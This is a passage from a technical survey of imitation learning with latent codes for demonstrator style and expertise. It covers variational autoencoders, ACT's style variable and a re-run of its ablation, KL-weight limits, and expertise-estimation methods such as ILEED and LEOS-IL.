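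Ideally, training would maximise log p(τ), the log-probability that the whole model gives to the demonstration. That would mean averaging over every possible code, which is usually intractable, so training maximises a lower bound instead. This is the evidence lower bound:

log p(τ) ≥ E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, z) ] + E[ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, z) ] − KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ),

where the averages are over codes drawn from q(z | τ).

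The first term is the behaviour cloning objective with the code as an extra input. The second rewards predicting the states, so the code also has to help predict where the demonstrator went. The third subtracts a penalty for the information the code carries. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, from which the program would draw codes if it had seen no demonstration. The more precisely the encoder singles out a code for one demonstration, the further q lies from the prior and the larger the penalty. As with InfoGAIL's bound on mutual information, the gap between the bound and the quantity it bounds is a KL divergence, here from q to the true distribution of codes given the demonstration.

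A small example shows when a code is worth using. Suppose each recording contains three passes, and half of the drivers always pass on the left while the other half always pass on the right. The code has two values that are equally likely under the prior, and only the side of each pass is uncertain.

| Use of the code | Log-probability of the three passes | Cost of the code | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
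| Ignored | −2.079 | 0 | −2.079 |
| Stores the driver's side | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

A policy that ignores the code must give each side a probability of one half on every pass, so it loses ln 2 three times. If the code stores the side, the loss is ln 2 only once. With one pass per recording, both rows would be −0.693. An autoencoder therefore gains most from storing habits that recur throughout a recording, and such habits are a large part of what "style" means.

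The balance depends on how heavily training weights the penalty. If the weight is too high, the code can end up carrying no information, a failure called posterior collapse. Morton and Kochenderfer found that the weight had to be far below 1, or training would do more to shrink the penalty than to improve the policy. They raised it gradually to 0.05. The bound above sums the log-probabilities, but they averaged them over 50 steps. Dividing the whole bound by 50 would give the penalty a weight of 0.02, so 0.05 is stricter than the bound itself. Their code still controlled the car at 0.05, since the cars settled near the desired speeds of the four classes when they set the code by hand.

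### Adding GAIL to the autoencoder

The autoencoder's policy has the usual weakness of behaviour cloning, which Wang and colleagues correct with a second training stage. They sample a code from the encoder for a recorded demonstration, run the policy with that code in the simulator, and use a discriminator to compare the resulting rollout with the demonstration. Unlike InfoGAIL's discriminator, this one also receives the code, so it can penalise a rollout that shows good driving but doesn't match the style of the demonstrated driver.

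Conditioning the discriminator also makes the policy less likely to drop some behaviours. Wang and colleagues show that, with an exact encoder and an ideal discriminator, their objective becomes a Jensen–Shannon divergence for each code, averaged over the codes. If a code already determines which way a driver passes, the policy has only one behaviour to match under that code.

They tested the method on three simulated bodies. For a robot arm that reached for different targets, the autoencoder alone was enough, and codes halfway between those of two demonstrations moved the arm to points in between. For a two-legged walker, they used 1,200 demonstrations from 60 policies that moved forwards or backwards at various speeds. The autoencoder alone imitated some of these but performed poorly overall, while GAIL alone blended different gaits together. Adding the second stage to the autoencoder made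 the walker much more reliable and brought its speed closer to the demonstration's. On a humanoid with 62 degrees of freedom, the second stage greatly reduced the number of falls.

### Telling codes apart and reproducing what people did

InfoGAIL's information term rewards codes that a network can distinguish in the policy's own rollouts. The autoencoder's evidence lower bound instead averages over the demonstrations, so a difference between two codes helps only if it makes some recorded action or state easier to predict. Training therefore does not reward the autoencoder for producing a style that nobody demonstrated, although codes between those inferred from the demonstrations may still produce new behaviour.

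Burn-InfoGAIL is closer to InfoGAIL in this respect, even though it takes its codes from recordings. Q succeeds when it infers the same code from the policy's rollout as from the burn-in demonstration. This presumably favours features that carry over from the demonstration to the rollout, such as speed, and the code doesn't have to explain everything the driver did.

For the same reason, an autoencoder is likely to store clumsiness. Suppose half of the drivers also brake late at all three corners, independently of the side on which they pass. Storing this habit saves as much as storing the side did, a net 1.386 nats, so an autoencoder with enough room in its code gains by storing both. A two-valued InfoGAIL code reaches its maximum with either one alone and gains nothing from the other.

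Storing a slip that happens only once takes about as much information as it saves, but a lack of skill usually shows up repeatedly. The policy's output can also include the spread of the actions, as it does in the models of Wang and colleagues and of Morton and Kochenderfer, so a code can record that a driver steers erratically even if no single wobble is predictable. The bound has no term for return, and it doesn't distinguish a lack of skill, such as late braking, from a style, such as passing on the left.

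The reward used to train the walkers in Wang and colleagues' data specified little besides speed, and many of the walkers developed idiosyncratic gaits. Wang and colleagues note that this variety would be undesirable for most purposes, but they welcome it as a test of whether their method can reproduce it. The humanoid's styles include a plain walk and a drunk one. An animator may well want a code for staggering, but someone training a delivery robot would want to know which codes to avoid, and the autoencoder doesn't identify them.

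### Behaviours between and beyond the demonstrations

If a code captures a style such as speed, setting it to new values should produce new speeds. In *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) aim to produce new behaviours that still accomplish the task. For example, if a robot runs at 1 and 3 m/s in the demonstrations, they want codes that make it run at 2 and 4 m/s as well.

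They first show why InfoGAIL with a continuous code is unsuited to this. In a simple maze, the demonstrators all walk to the same goal but pass through different points on the way. A heavier weight on the information term made the policy stray from the demonstrations in arbitrary directions, often without reaching the goal. When the code was forced to change smoothly with position, the paths spread out more evenly but still did not necessarily lead to the goal.

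Their method, Guided Strategy Discovery, estimates which parts of the state-action space matter to the task and encourages variety only there. It splits the discriminator's score into f(s, a), which is the same for all codes, and g(s, a, z), which depends on the code. Training penalises large values of g and so moves as much as possible into f. The intention is for f to be high wherever demonstrators go, including the whole region across which their routes differ. The method then limits how much the inferred code may change between one state-action pair and the next:

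‖μ(s, a) − μ(s′, a′)‖ ≤ c · d · f(s′, a′).

Here μ is the mean of the inferred code, d is the distance between the two pairs, and c is a constant. If f is 0.9 at the next pair, the code may change nine times as much as it could if f were 0.1. Entering a region where f is near zero barely changes the inferred code, so the policy gets no extra reward for variety. The method also weights the constraint by f(s, a) so that the network doesn't use up codes on regions that don't matter.

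Sreeramdass and colleagues tested this on a running robot with different speeds, a car that changes lanes at different distances behind another, and a robot arm that puts an object down in different places. They divided each range into five intervals. To test interpolation they trained on the first, third and fifth and asked for behaviours in the second and fourth. To test extrapolation they trained on the second and fourth and asked for the first and fifth. Each interval had only five demonstrations. They then drew up to 50 random codes and measured how close the best one came to the behaviour they wanted. The average errors for extrapolation with 50 codes were:

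| Task | Distance between interval centres | InfoGAIL | Best other variant | Guided Strategy Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running speed (m/s) | 1.0 | 0.697 | 0.505 | 0.472 |
| Lane-change distance (m) | 7.3 | 3.943 | 1.399 | 0.695 |
| Object position (m) | 0.16 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

Sreeramdass and colleagues report average improvements over the next best method of 24.6% for extrapolation and 18.3% for interpolation. Most of this comes from the lane-change task, where the error was about half that of the next best method. For running speed, extrapolation improved by about 7%, and one of the other InfoGAIL variants was slightly better at interpolation. The runner's remaining error of 0.47 m/s is nearly half the distance to the centre of the nearest demonstrated interval, so the method extrapolated only part of the way.

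To check that the new behaviours still did the task, they ran the policy with 1,500 random codes and computed the average return under a reward not used in training. Guided Strategy Discovery matched or exceeded the other variants in five of the six combinations of task and split. Measuring return is a better check than Wang and colleagues' comparison of speeds, because a policy can match a demonstrator's speed and still do the task badly. But the rewards allowed a range of styles. The runner scored a point for every step in which it moved forwards, however slowly, so the difference in speed was one of style even on the narrow definition.

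In a further test with human demonstrations, an expert guided a robot arm by hand through five push strokes and five lobs in table tennis, and the policies then trained in simulation. A code counted as successful if the policy returned the ball with it in at least three of five attempts, and only successful codes counted towards the variety of ball heights. Guided Strategy Discovery had the highest success rate and the greatest variety.

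The exact margins warrant some caution because the researchers tuned every method on the same held-out behaviours they used to score it. A more basic limitation is that they assume all the demonstrations are optimal for the task. The method learns f from the states demonstrators visit and never from the reward, so if half the drivers brake late, the states that result from late braking will count as relevant to the task. A method that extrapolates from those drivers could then produce a car that brakes later than any of them.

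## The style variable in Action Chunking Transformers

The autoencoders in the last section infer one code from a whole recording. Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), a method for training robot arms, infers a new code for every two seconds of movement. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) call this code the "style variable" in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. They reported that policies trained on human demonstrations without it almost always failed. A re-run in September 2026 found no such drop in success, and direct measurements suggest that the variable carries almost no information on ACT's own tasks.

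### Predicting 100 actions at once

Zhao and colleagues built a pair of cheap robot arms that a person controls by moving a smaller pair by hand. The system records the positions of the smaller arms 50 times a second as the actions. The tasks include pushing a battery into a remote control and prying the lid off a condiment cup, where an error of a few millimetres causes failure. Most tasks had 50 demonstrations of 8 to 14 seconds each.

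A policy that predicts one action at a time makes 400 predictions in an eight-second task, and the small errors of behaviour cloning can build up with each one. ACT predicts the next k actions from one observation. With k = 100, a chunk lasts two seconds and the same task needs only four predictions. Each action sets 14 joint positions, so the policy outputs 1,400 numbers at once.

Chunks also help with pauses. If the demonstrator stops for half a second, a single-step policy has no record of how long the arms have been still, so it may never move them again. A chunk can contain the whole pause and the movement after it.

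On two simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, and fell slightly with longer chunks. ACT can also use temporal ensembling, which means predicting a new chunk at every step and averaging the overlapping predictions for the current action. This added 3.3 points. Why chunking works is less clear. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports tests in simulation and on real robots in which the usual explanations, including the smaller number of predictions, did not account for the gain.

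### A code for every chunk

ACT is a conditional variational autoencoder, so its decoder receives the current observation as well as the latent code.

1. Pick a moment in a demonstration and take the observation o and the next 100 actions a.
2. Give the encoder the arms' joint positions and the 100 actions, but not the camera images, which would slow training. It outputs a Gaussian distribution for each of 32 numbers.
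3. Draw the code z from those distributions.
4. Give the decoder, which is the policy, the images, the joint positions and z. It predicts the 100 actions.
5. Update both networks to reduce the prediction error and a penalty on the information in the code.

At run time there are no future actions to encode, so Zhao and colleagues discard the encoder and set z to zero, the mean of the prior. The policy then always gives the same output for the same observation, which makes it easier to evaluate. *PGDG* (2026), which trains ACT on successful two-armed trajectories, also sets z to zero. Because z is fixed, ACT never uses it to choose a style. If left-hand passes had z values near −1 and right-hand passes near +1, zero would fall between them, where the decoder had little training.

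Inferring a separate code for each chunk also reduces the benefit of storing lasting habits. In the earlier example of three passes per recording, the code stored the driver's side once and saved information on every pass. If each pass is in a separate chunk, the side has to be stored three times, which takes as much information as it saves.

One person gave all the human demonstrations in the original experiments. Zhao and colleagues wanted to model variation within that person's behaviour, such as where in mid-air one gripper passed a piece of tape to the other. They recorded only successful demonstrations for the simulated tasks. So these experiments can't show whether the variable separates one demonstrator's style from another's, or style from skill.

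### What one nat costs

ACT's training loss is

L = mean |aᵢ − âᵢ| + β Σ_d KL( q(z_d | a, o) ‖ N(0, 1) ).

The first term is the average absolute error over the 1,400 numbers in the chunk, after each joint's values are rescaled. The second is β times the sum of the KL divergences from the encoder's 32 distributions to the prior, a standard Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues set β to 10.

*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) measured an average prediction error of about 0.090 in trained policies. Each nat of KL divergence adds 10 to the loss, while eliminating prediction error would subtract only about 0.09. Storing a choice between two equally common ways of acting takes 0.693 nats, which adds 6.93 to the loss, or 77 times the entire error. Lower prediction error can therefore offset at most 0.009 nats of KL divergence.

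The weight of 10 is larger than it looks because the first term is an average and the second is a sum. If the loss also summed the 1,400 errors, the same balance would require a weight of 14,000. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with an average size of 0.09, the weight that would make the loss an evidence lower bound is 0.09/1,400, or about 0.00006. ACT's penalty is more than 150,000 times as heavy as that, while Morton and Kochenderfer's was only two and a half times as heavy as the bound required.

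The encoder can most easily avoid the KL penalty by outputting the prior for every chunk. The KL divergence is then zero, z is noise unrelated to the actions, and the decoder learns to predict without it. This is called posterior collapse. A collapsed ACT policy is effectively behaviour cloning in chunks with a useless extra input, so setting z to zero at run time does little harm.

Without a useful style code, the policy has to predict a single chunk of actions for each observation. Minimising absolute error leads it to predict the median, so if demonstrators pass an obstacle on different sides, the policy takes the majority's side instead of averaging the two paths. However, the median is taken separately for each number in the chunk. Suppose three drivers each steer left at two of three moments and go straight at the other, and each goes straight at a different moment. The median action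 is then to steer left at all three moments, which none of the drivers did.

### The original ablation and Kang's re-run

Zhao and colleagues tested the encoder by removing it, which is called an ablation. They used two simulated tasks: passing a cube between the robot's grippers and inserting a peg into a socket in mid-air. Removing the encoder made almost no difference when the demonstrations came from a scripted controller. With human demonstrations, the average success rate fell from 35.3% to 2%, and they concluded that training with the encoder was crucial for learning from people.

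That is hard to reconcile with a penalty that lets the latent code carry almost no information. The first author, Tony Zhao, also wrote in a 2023 discussion of the code that this part of the method "might not matter much", and Kang notes that several later systems leave the encoder out or make it optional. Comparisons on other tasks have given mixed results. The original paper did not report how long the ablated policies trained or how many training runs it used, and the released code has no option to remove the encoder.

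Kang patched the original code to remove the encoder and trained policies on the same human demonstrations. For the first re-run, he took the demonstrations from a public release that had compressed the camera images as video. He trained three pairs of policies for 10,000 steps, the length suggested in the code's instructions, and used temporal ensembling. The policies without the encoder succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for those with it. Most of the difference came from the cube task, where the success rates were 72.4% without the encoder and 35.9% with it.

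Kang could not confirm this reversal with the original images. The first three pairs favoured the encoder, but the differences varied widely, so Kang trained seven more. Over all ten pairs, the encoder's average advantage was 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6.

| Average of the two tasks, human demonstrations | With encoder | Without encoder | Difference (points) |
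|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 35.3% | 2.0% | +33.3 |
| Kang, compressed images, 10,000 steps | 26.0% | 45.2% | −19.1 |
| Kang, compressed images, 100,000 steps | 44.4% | 47.2% | −2.7 |
| Kang, original images, 10,000 steps | | | +3.3 (−7.0 to +13.6) |
| Kang, original images, 100,000 steps | | | +3.9 (−3.7 to +11.5) |

The differences in the table were calculated from unrounded rates. The ten-pair interval includes both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm, so it would be wrong to conclude that the encoder has no effect on success. But a benefit of 33 points is far outside the interval. The first re-run also shows how misleading three training runs can be, although the image compression may have contributed to that result.

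### Possible causes of the published drop

Kang looked for a setting that would reproduce the 2%. One possibility was how the code selects the saved version of a policy to test. It keeps the version with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations. This loss is the prediction error, plus ten times the KL divergence for policies with the encoder, and it doesn't measure success at the task. In the cube task with compressed images, policies with the encoder did 20 points worse with the selected version than with the final one, while the others did only two points worse. In Kang's own implementation, though, selection increased the encoder's lead from 6.2 points to 10.4.

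Training length changed which policy performed better, and temporal ensembling mostly helped the policies without the encoder. None of these settings brought the two-task average without the encoder down to 2%. The published drop remains unexplained, and explaining it would require the records of the original ablation.

Kang also tested whether the encoder might help in training even if its code contains nothing useful, for example because the random input makes the policy more robust. He replaced the encoder's output with random noise during training and still set z to zero at run time. On the cube task, these policies succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.4% for policies trained with the encoder and 74.2% for policies trained with neither the encoder nor noise. Removing the encoder from the original implementation cut the number of stored parameters by about a fifth and sped up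 training by 7.8%.

### Measuring what the code carries

Success rates can't show whether the code contains information, because ACT sets it to zero before the robot acts. Kang therefore measured the code directly. He counted a dimension as active if its inferred mean varied noticeably from chunk to chunk, with a variance above 0.01. To see whether the decoder used the code, he compared its error with the encoder's code and its error with a code of zero:

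reconstruction benefit = (E_zero − E_sample) / E_zero.

With β at 10, no dimension of the style variable was active on the cube task at any point in training, and the reconstruction benefit was close to zero. The peg task gave the same result, and so did the original code with the original images.

Kang then lowered β in stages to 0.001, training one policy on the cube task for each value. The code still had no active dimensions and gave almost no reconstruction benefit. At 0.001 the KL divergence was about 0.0021 nats, which is an upper limit on the average information in the code and far below the 0.693 nats needed to store a choice between two equally likely options. The KL penalty alone does not readily explain this result. At that weight, storing such a choice would add about 0.0007 to the loss, which a reduction in error of less than 1% would offset. Either the demonstrations contain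 little that is worth storing, or training fails to find it. Kang lists differences in how fast the encoder and decoder learn, and noise in the sampled codes, as other possible causes.

He also changed the penalty so that each dimension could have some KL divergence without being penalized, a common remedy for posterior collapse. As many as 32 dimensions became active, but the reconstruction benefit stayed near zero. So an active dimension isn't enough to show that the decoder uses the code.

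Kang applied the measurements to PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block, to check that they could detect a useful code. At β = 0.01, two of the 32 dimensions were active and the code cut the reconstruction error by 14.4%. The measurements can therefore detect a useful code, and a code of this kind can help on some tasks even though it was nearly empty on the cube task. However, the PushT code may have stored smaller details of the movement rather than a choice between styles, since Datres and colleagues found almost no distinct alternatives on that task.

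On the cube task, the code became useful for reconstruction only when Kang removed the penalty altogether, and the benefit was then 84%. This figure compares two inputs to the same decoder, which had learned to rely on the code, so it doesn't mean the policy predicts 84% better than one trained without an encoder.

Kang next tested whether this unpenalised code described a style. He trained simple predictors on the codes from some demonstrations and tested them on others. An R² of 1 means the predictors were perfect, and 0 means they did no better than always guessing the average.

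| Property to predict | R² |
|---|---|
| Timing, speed, smoothness or path length of the whole demonstration | +0.002 at best |
| Average speed within the chunk | 0.61 |
| Average squared jerk within the chunk | 0.50 |

More flexible predictors, applied after longer training, also failed to predict the whole-demonstration properties reliably. The code described how the arms would move over the next two seconds, which the encoder had just received as input, but gave almost no indication of whether the whole demonstration was fast or smooth, so it is a poor measure of style. However, the demonstrations may not have contained much recurring variation. Data from several people with clearly different habits would be a fairer test of whether a chunk code can capture style.

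### A choice planted in the data

Perhaps ACT's tasks don't require a style variable. To test this, Kang made a version of the cube task that should need one. A scripted controller passed the cube either high or low, depending on a coin flip, and succeeded every time. At the start of a demonstration, the images and joint positions didn't show whether the pass would be high or low, so a policy with only those inputs had to guess. The encoder could infer the choice from the future actions.

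With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 10, the code still gave little reconstruction benefit early in the task. A separate classifier recovered the handover height from the encoder's means 57% to 73% of the time, so the means contained some information about it. But the codes sampled around those means were too noisy to help the decoder much. Without the penalty, the classifier was right every time and the reconstruction benefit was 72%.

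Kang also tried much smaller penalties. At β = 0.0001, the reconstruction benefit ranged from 0.2% to 70.7% across three training runs, and at β = 0.00001 it was consistently between 75.8% and 83.3%. For errors of about 0.09, the evidence lower bound suggests a β of 0.00006, which lies between these two penalties, though the error on the scripted data may differ.

At β = 0.00001, however, the policies succeeded less often than matching policies trained without an encoder, likely because the decoder had learned to get the choice from z, which ACT set to zero at run time. Without the penalty, replacing the inferred z with zero made the early reconstruction error 3.6 times as large. In ACT, a heavy penalty leaves z empty, while a very light one trains the policy to depend on information it won't have when it controls the robot.

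Kang worked alone, and all of his experiments were in simulation. Many of the code measurements come from one training run per setting. They cover two ACT tasks and PushT, and none involved several demonstrators with known styles. He has released his source code and results, so other researchers can repeat the tests on real robots and more varied data.

### How light the penalty must be

Datres and colleagues did not train ACT, but they derived an upper limit on the penalty for any policy of this type that is to preserve distinct behaviours. Let C be the loss of a policy with an empty code, so that its KL divergence is zero. If training finds the best solution, the total loss can't exceed C, because the empty code was always an option. The penalty is part of that loss, so β times the KL divergence can't exceed C either. The information that the code carries about the action, beyond what the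 state gives, is no greater than the KL divergence. Therefore

information ≤ C / β.

If the policy needs at least b nats to reproduce the demonstrated behaviours, β must be below C/b. For two equally common routes, reproducing the right one at least nine times in ten takes 0.368 nats, as in the earlier passing example. In the two-route navigation task, C was 0.459, so the limit on β was 0.459/0.368, or 1.25. A four-route task needs more information, and its limit was 0.365.

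For ACT's cube task, if C is roughly the 0.090 that Kang measured, the same calculation implies that β would have to be below 0.245 to preserve a two-way choice with this accuracy. ACT's default β is about 40 times that limit. Datres and colleagues likewise conclude that ACT's default is likely to produce policies with only one way of acting in each state.

Staying below the limit is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the code will be useful. Datres and colleagues trained policies with a range of penalties and then drew random codes from the prior to see whether the policies completed a valid route:

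| β | Two routes: information about the route (nats) | Success | Four routes: information about the route (nats) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.693 | 77% | 1.386 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 0.691 | 97% | 1.268 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.566 | 90% | 0.000 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0% | 0.000 | 0% |

With four routes, the code already carried no information at β = 0.04, about a ninth of the limit. At the lightest penalty, β = 0.001, the code identified the route perfectly, but in the two-route task the policy succeeded less often than at 0.01. A light penalty lets the inferred codes move away from the prior, so a code drawn at random is more likely to be one the decoder was rarely trained on.

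They suggest choosing β from one trial run with a penalty light enough to keep the code informative. If that run has prediction error R and KL divergence D, its solution beats the empty code when R + βD is less than the empty code's loss, C. This means β must be less than (C − R)/D, and they halve this value for safety. The rule gave 0.125 for two routes and 0.0138 for four, and every value they tested below these recommendations preserved the routes to the required accuracy. Unlike the theoretical limit, the rule accounts for how much a code improves prediction.

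Another option is to change what the penalty measures. ACT's penalty compares the code distribution for each chunk with the prior, so any information that distinguishes one chunk from another increases the penalty. Datres and colleagues also tested penalties that only require the codes for all the chunks, pooled together, to resemble the prior. Codes for left and right passes can then occupy separate regions without being penalized for the difference. Under one such penalty, codes inferred from demonstrations produced valid routes 72% of the time, averaged over four tasks, compared with 65% under the ordinary penalty. But codes drawn from the prior produced valid routes only 57% of the time, compared with 61% under the ordinary penalty, so the information was harder to use without a demonstration to encode.

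These changes all let z hold information without specifying what it should be about. *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics* (2025) instead adds a training term to ACT that penalises wrong predictions of weak labels from z. The aim is for a robot to follow instructions about how to move while it is working, for example while wiping a whiteboard. This makes z useful at run time, but its meaning then comes partly from the labels, which ACT was supposed to do without.

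## Hidden variables for expertise: ILEED and LEOS-IL

The latent codes described so far could hold style, skill or both, because their training objectives did not specify which. Another group of methods assumes that all demonstrators aim at the same optimal behaviour and differ only in how often, or how closely, they achieve it. The hidden variable therefore represents each person's expertise, and training uses it to give experts more influence. These methods require labels showing who gave each demonstration, but not how skilled each person is.

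### ILEED: one policy plus random mistakes

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present a method called ILEED. It learns a single policy π\*, together with an expertise level eᵢ(s) between 0 and 1 for each demonstrator i in each state s. The model of a demonstrator's behaviour is

πᵢ(a | s) = eᵢ(s) π\*(a | s) + (1 − eᵢ(s)) / |A|,

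where |A| is the number of available actions. A demonstrator with expertise 1 acts exactly like the optimal policy, and one with expertise 0 picks an action at random.

ILEED computes the expertise level from two learned lists of numbers. One describes the abilities a state requires, and the other describes how much of each the demonstrator has. ILEED multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the results and squashes the sum to between 0 and 1. One person can therefore be an expert at washing dishes and a novice at vacuuming. Training adjusts the policy and the lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise level were 1, the method would be behaviour cloning.

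In an example from Beliaev and colleagues, the optimal policy in one state picks the first of three actions 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. One demonstrator follows this policy, while another picks the first action 40% of the time and the others 30% each. Behaviour cloning learns the average, 60%. ILEED recovers the 80% by giving the weaker demonstrator an expertise of 0.143, since 0.143 × 0.8 + 0.857 / 3 = 0.4. This works because random mistakes can only make the action probabilities more even, so whoever acts more predictably in a state gets the higher expertise.

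Predictability is a reasonable sign of skill when mistakes are random. But suppose one driver brakes too late at every corner, while another alternates between two good lines. With three possible actions and equal data from both drivers, the best-fitting policy always brakes late, and the better driver's estimated expertise is 0.

Two explanations can also fit the same data equally well. If there are only two actions and everyone passes on the left 80% of the time, the optimal policy may go left 80% of the time and everyone may be an expert, or the optimal policy may always go left and everyone may have an expertise of 0.6. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the data can rule out such alternatives if the abilities each state calls for are known and overlap enough between states. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that every demonstrator visits every state.

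### Tests of ILEED

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on a robot task, placing a square nut on a rod, with demonstrations from six people of varying proficiency. Across seven combinations of demonstrators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for behaviour cloning with a memory of past states. When trained on data from all six people, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time.

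Chess ratings provide an independent measure of skill for checking ILEED's estimates. ILEED was trained, without access to the ratings, on endgames with only kings and pawns from online players in five rating groups. The estimated expertise rose with each group, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, though the differences are small.

Only one experiment let expertise vary by state. Three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three small grid-world tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44 out of 1, and ILEED reached 0.70 by combining their strengths. A version with a single expertise level per demonstrator reached only 0.19. The demonstrators' mistakes were designed to be random, which suited the model. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that one number per state is a simple way to describe human mistakes.

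### How a minority style lowers estimated expertise

ILEED's equation has no place for two demonstrators who reliably choose different good actions. Suppose that drivers behind a slow car can pass on the left, pass on the right or stay behind it. Of 100 drivers, 80 always go left and 20 always go right. Two explanations are then available:

| Explanation | Expertise of the 20 when passing | Average log-likelihood per pass |
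|---|---|---|
| The policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20% | 1 | −0.500 |
| The policy always goes left | 0 | −0.220 |

Training maximises the likelihood, so it favours the explanation in which the 20 choose at random. That explanation gives their right-hand passes a probability of one third, while the mixed policy gives them only one fifth. It still describes them poorly, because they never went left or stayed behind.

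The result depends on the number of actions and the size of the minority. If a share q of the drivers go right, treating them as random lowers the log-likelihood by q ln |A| per pass, while the mixed policy lowers it by the entropy of the split. The low-expertise explanation therefore fits better with up to 12 actions for a 20% minority, and with up to about 53 for a 5% minority. The rarer a style is, the more easily ILEED misclassifies it as low expertise. These figures follow from ILEED's equation, not from an experiment.

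Letting expertise vary by state makes the mistake easier, because the model can then assign the 20 drivers full expertise except when they pass. With a single expertise level per person, a low value would also make their ordinary driving less probable. This protects the 20 drivers if they differ from the others in only a few decisions.

In ILEED's version for continuous actions, the optimal policy can have several peaks, and low expertise widens all of them. Each side can have its own peak, so all 100 drivers can count as experts, but the policy still has no input for choosing a side.

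### VILD and IRLEED: consistent habits as errors

The earlier *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each demonstrator picks the optimal action and then executes it with random noise. The variance of the noise measures lack of expertise, and training draws more often on demonstrators with low variance. If the optimal steering value is −1 and a driver always steers +1, the best-fitting variance is 4, even though the driver is consistent. Tangkaratt and colleagues treat learning from experts who act differently but equally well as a separate problem, which they leave to methods such as InfoGAIL.

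InfoGAIL was also tested on demonstrators who shared one policy and differed only in noise. On a simulated two-legged runner with one kind of noise, its average return was 1,244, compared with 4,559 for VILD. Some values of InfoGAIL's latent code produced good policies, but the average over randomly drawn values was poor. Since these demonstrators did not differ in style, the code probably captured differences in quality.

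*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) addresses ILEED's assumption that demonstrators are noisy versions of an expert. Its method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator a personal reward r + εᵢ as well as a level of randomness. It can therefore represent a driver who always passes on the right as having little randomness and a bias towards the right. Chen and colleagues' model of tennis players has nearly the same form, a shared reward plus a personal one. Chen and colleagues interpret the personal part as a strategy, while Beliaev and Pedarsani interpret it as an inaccurate idea of the true reward. We can't tell from the recordings which interpretation is right, because a demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the sum of the shared and personal parts.

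### LEOS-IL: from "who did this?" to "was it optimal?"

LEOS-IL, which Pan and colleagues propose in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drops the assumption that mistakes are random. It uses the mixture of an optimal and a suboptimal policy from the first section, where αᵢ is the weight of the optimal policy for demonstrator i. The suboptimal policy can take any form, but it must be the same for every demonstrator.

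The method's main product is an optimality score f(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the optimal policy. No pair has a label for this, but every pair has the name of its demonstrator. LEOS-IL therefore trains a classifier to predict the name, using a conversion from Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*. With the settings that Pan and colleagues use, the probability that demonstrator i gave a pair with score f is

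Tᵢ(f) = μᵢ [ αᵢ f + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − f) ] / Σⱼ μⱼ [ αⱼ f + (1 − αⱼ)(1 − f) ],

where μᵢ is demonstrator i's share of the data.

If six demonstrators have equal amounts of data and expertise levels spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, a pair with a score of 1 has a 30% chance of coming from the most expert and a 3.3% chance of coming from the least expert. For a pair with a score of 0, these chances are reversed. The network outputs f, the formula uses it to predict the demonstrator's name, and training corrects f whenever the prediction is poor.

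Lu and colleagues need the values of α in advance, and point out that no method can learn them from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Pan and colleagues assume that some pairs are certainly optimal and others certainly suboptimal. They then estimate the scores and expertise levels in turn:

1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the scoring network to predict the demonstrators' names, with the current expertise levels in the formula.
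3. Set each demonstrator's expertise to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the expertise levels end up nearly equal, start again from new random values.
5. Ask an expert to check the labels of a few pairs.

In the second stage, a new policy trains in the simulator with −ln(1 − f) as its reward. An action with a score f of 0.9 gets a reward of 2.30, and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.11. The scoring network also keeps training and treats the new policy's behaviour as suboptimal, much as GAIL's discriminator does. After each round, LEOS-IL relabels the highest-scoring fraction k of the demonstrated pairs as optimal. It stops relabelling once the selection stabilises.

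### Six simulated demonstrators

Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies. For each, they trained one policy with the true reward and used its final version as the optimal policy and an early version as the suboptimal one. They mixed pairs from the two to make six demonstrators with 5,000 samples each. The expertise levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. These were the average returns on Ant, a four-legged robot:

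| Method | Trains in the simulator | Expertise 0.1–0.9 | Expertise 0.05–0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEOS-IL | Yes | 6084.6 | 5932.0 |
| GAIL, optimal pairs only | Yes | 5660.4 | 5542.0 |
| GAIL, all pairs | Yes | 1387.2 | 1439.6 |
| ILEED | No | 1428.2 | 1376.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | No | 1341.8 | 1473.4 |

LEOS-IL did about as well as GAIL trained without the suboptimal data, which is impressive given that nine tenths of the data in the harder test were suboptimal. The comparison with ILEED is less fair because ILEED learns only from the recordings and assumes random mistakes, which an early version of a trained policy doesn't make. LEOS-IL's access to the simulator can't explain the whole gap, because GAIL also had access and did no better than ILEED when trained on all the pairs.

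The scores are averages over the last five saved versions of each policy, and the offline methods got worse late in training. On a swimming robot in the wide-range test, ILEED's best version scored 344.6, above LEOS-IL's final average of 305.4, but identifying that version requires the true reward.

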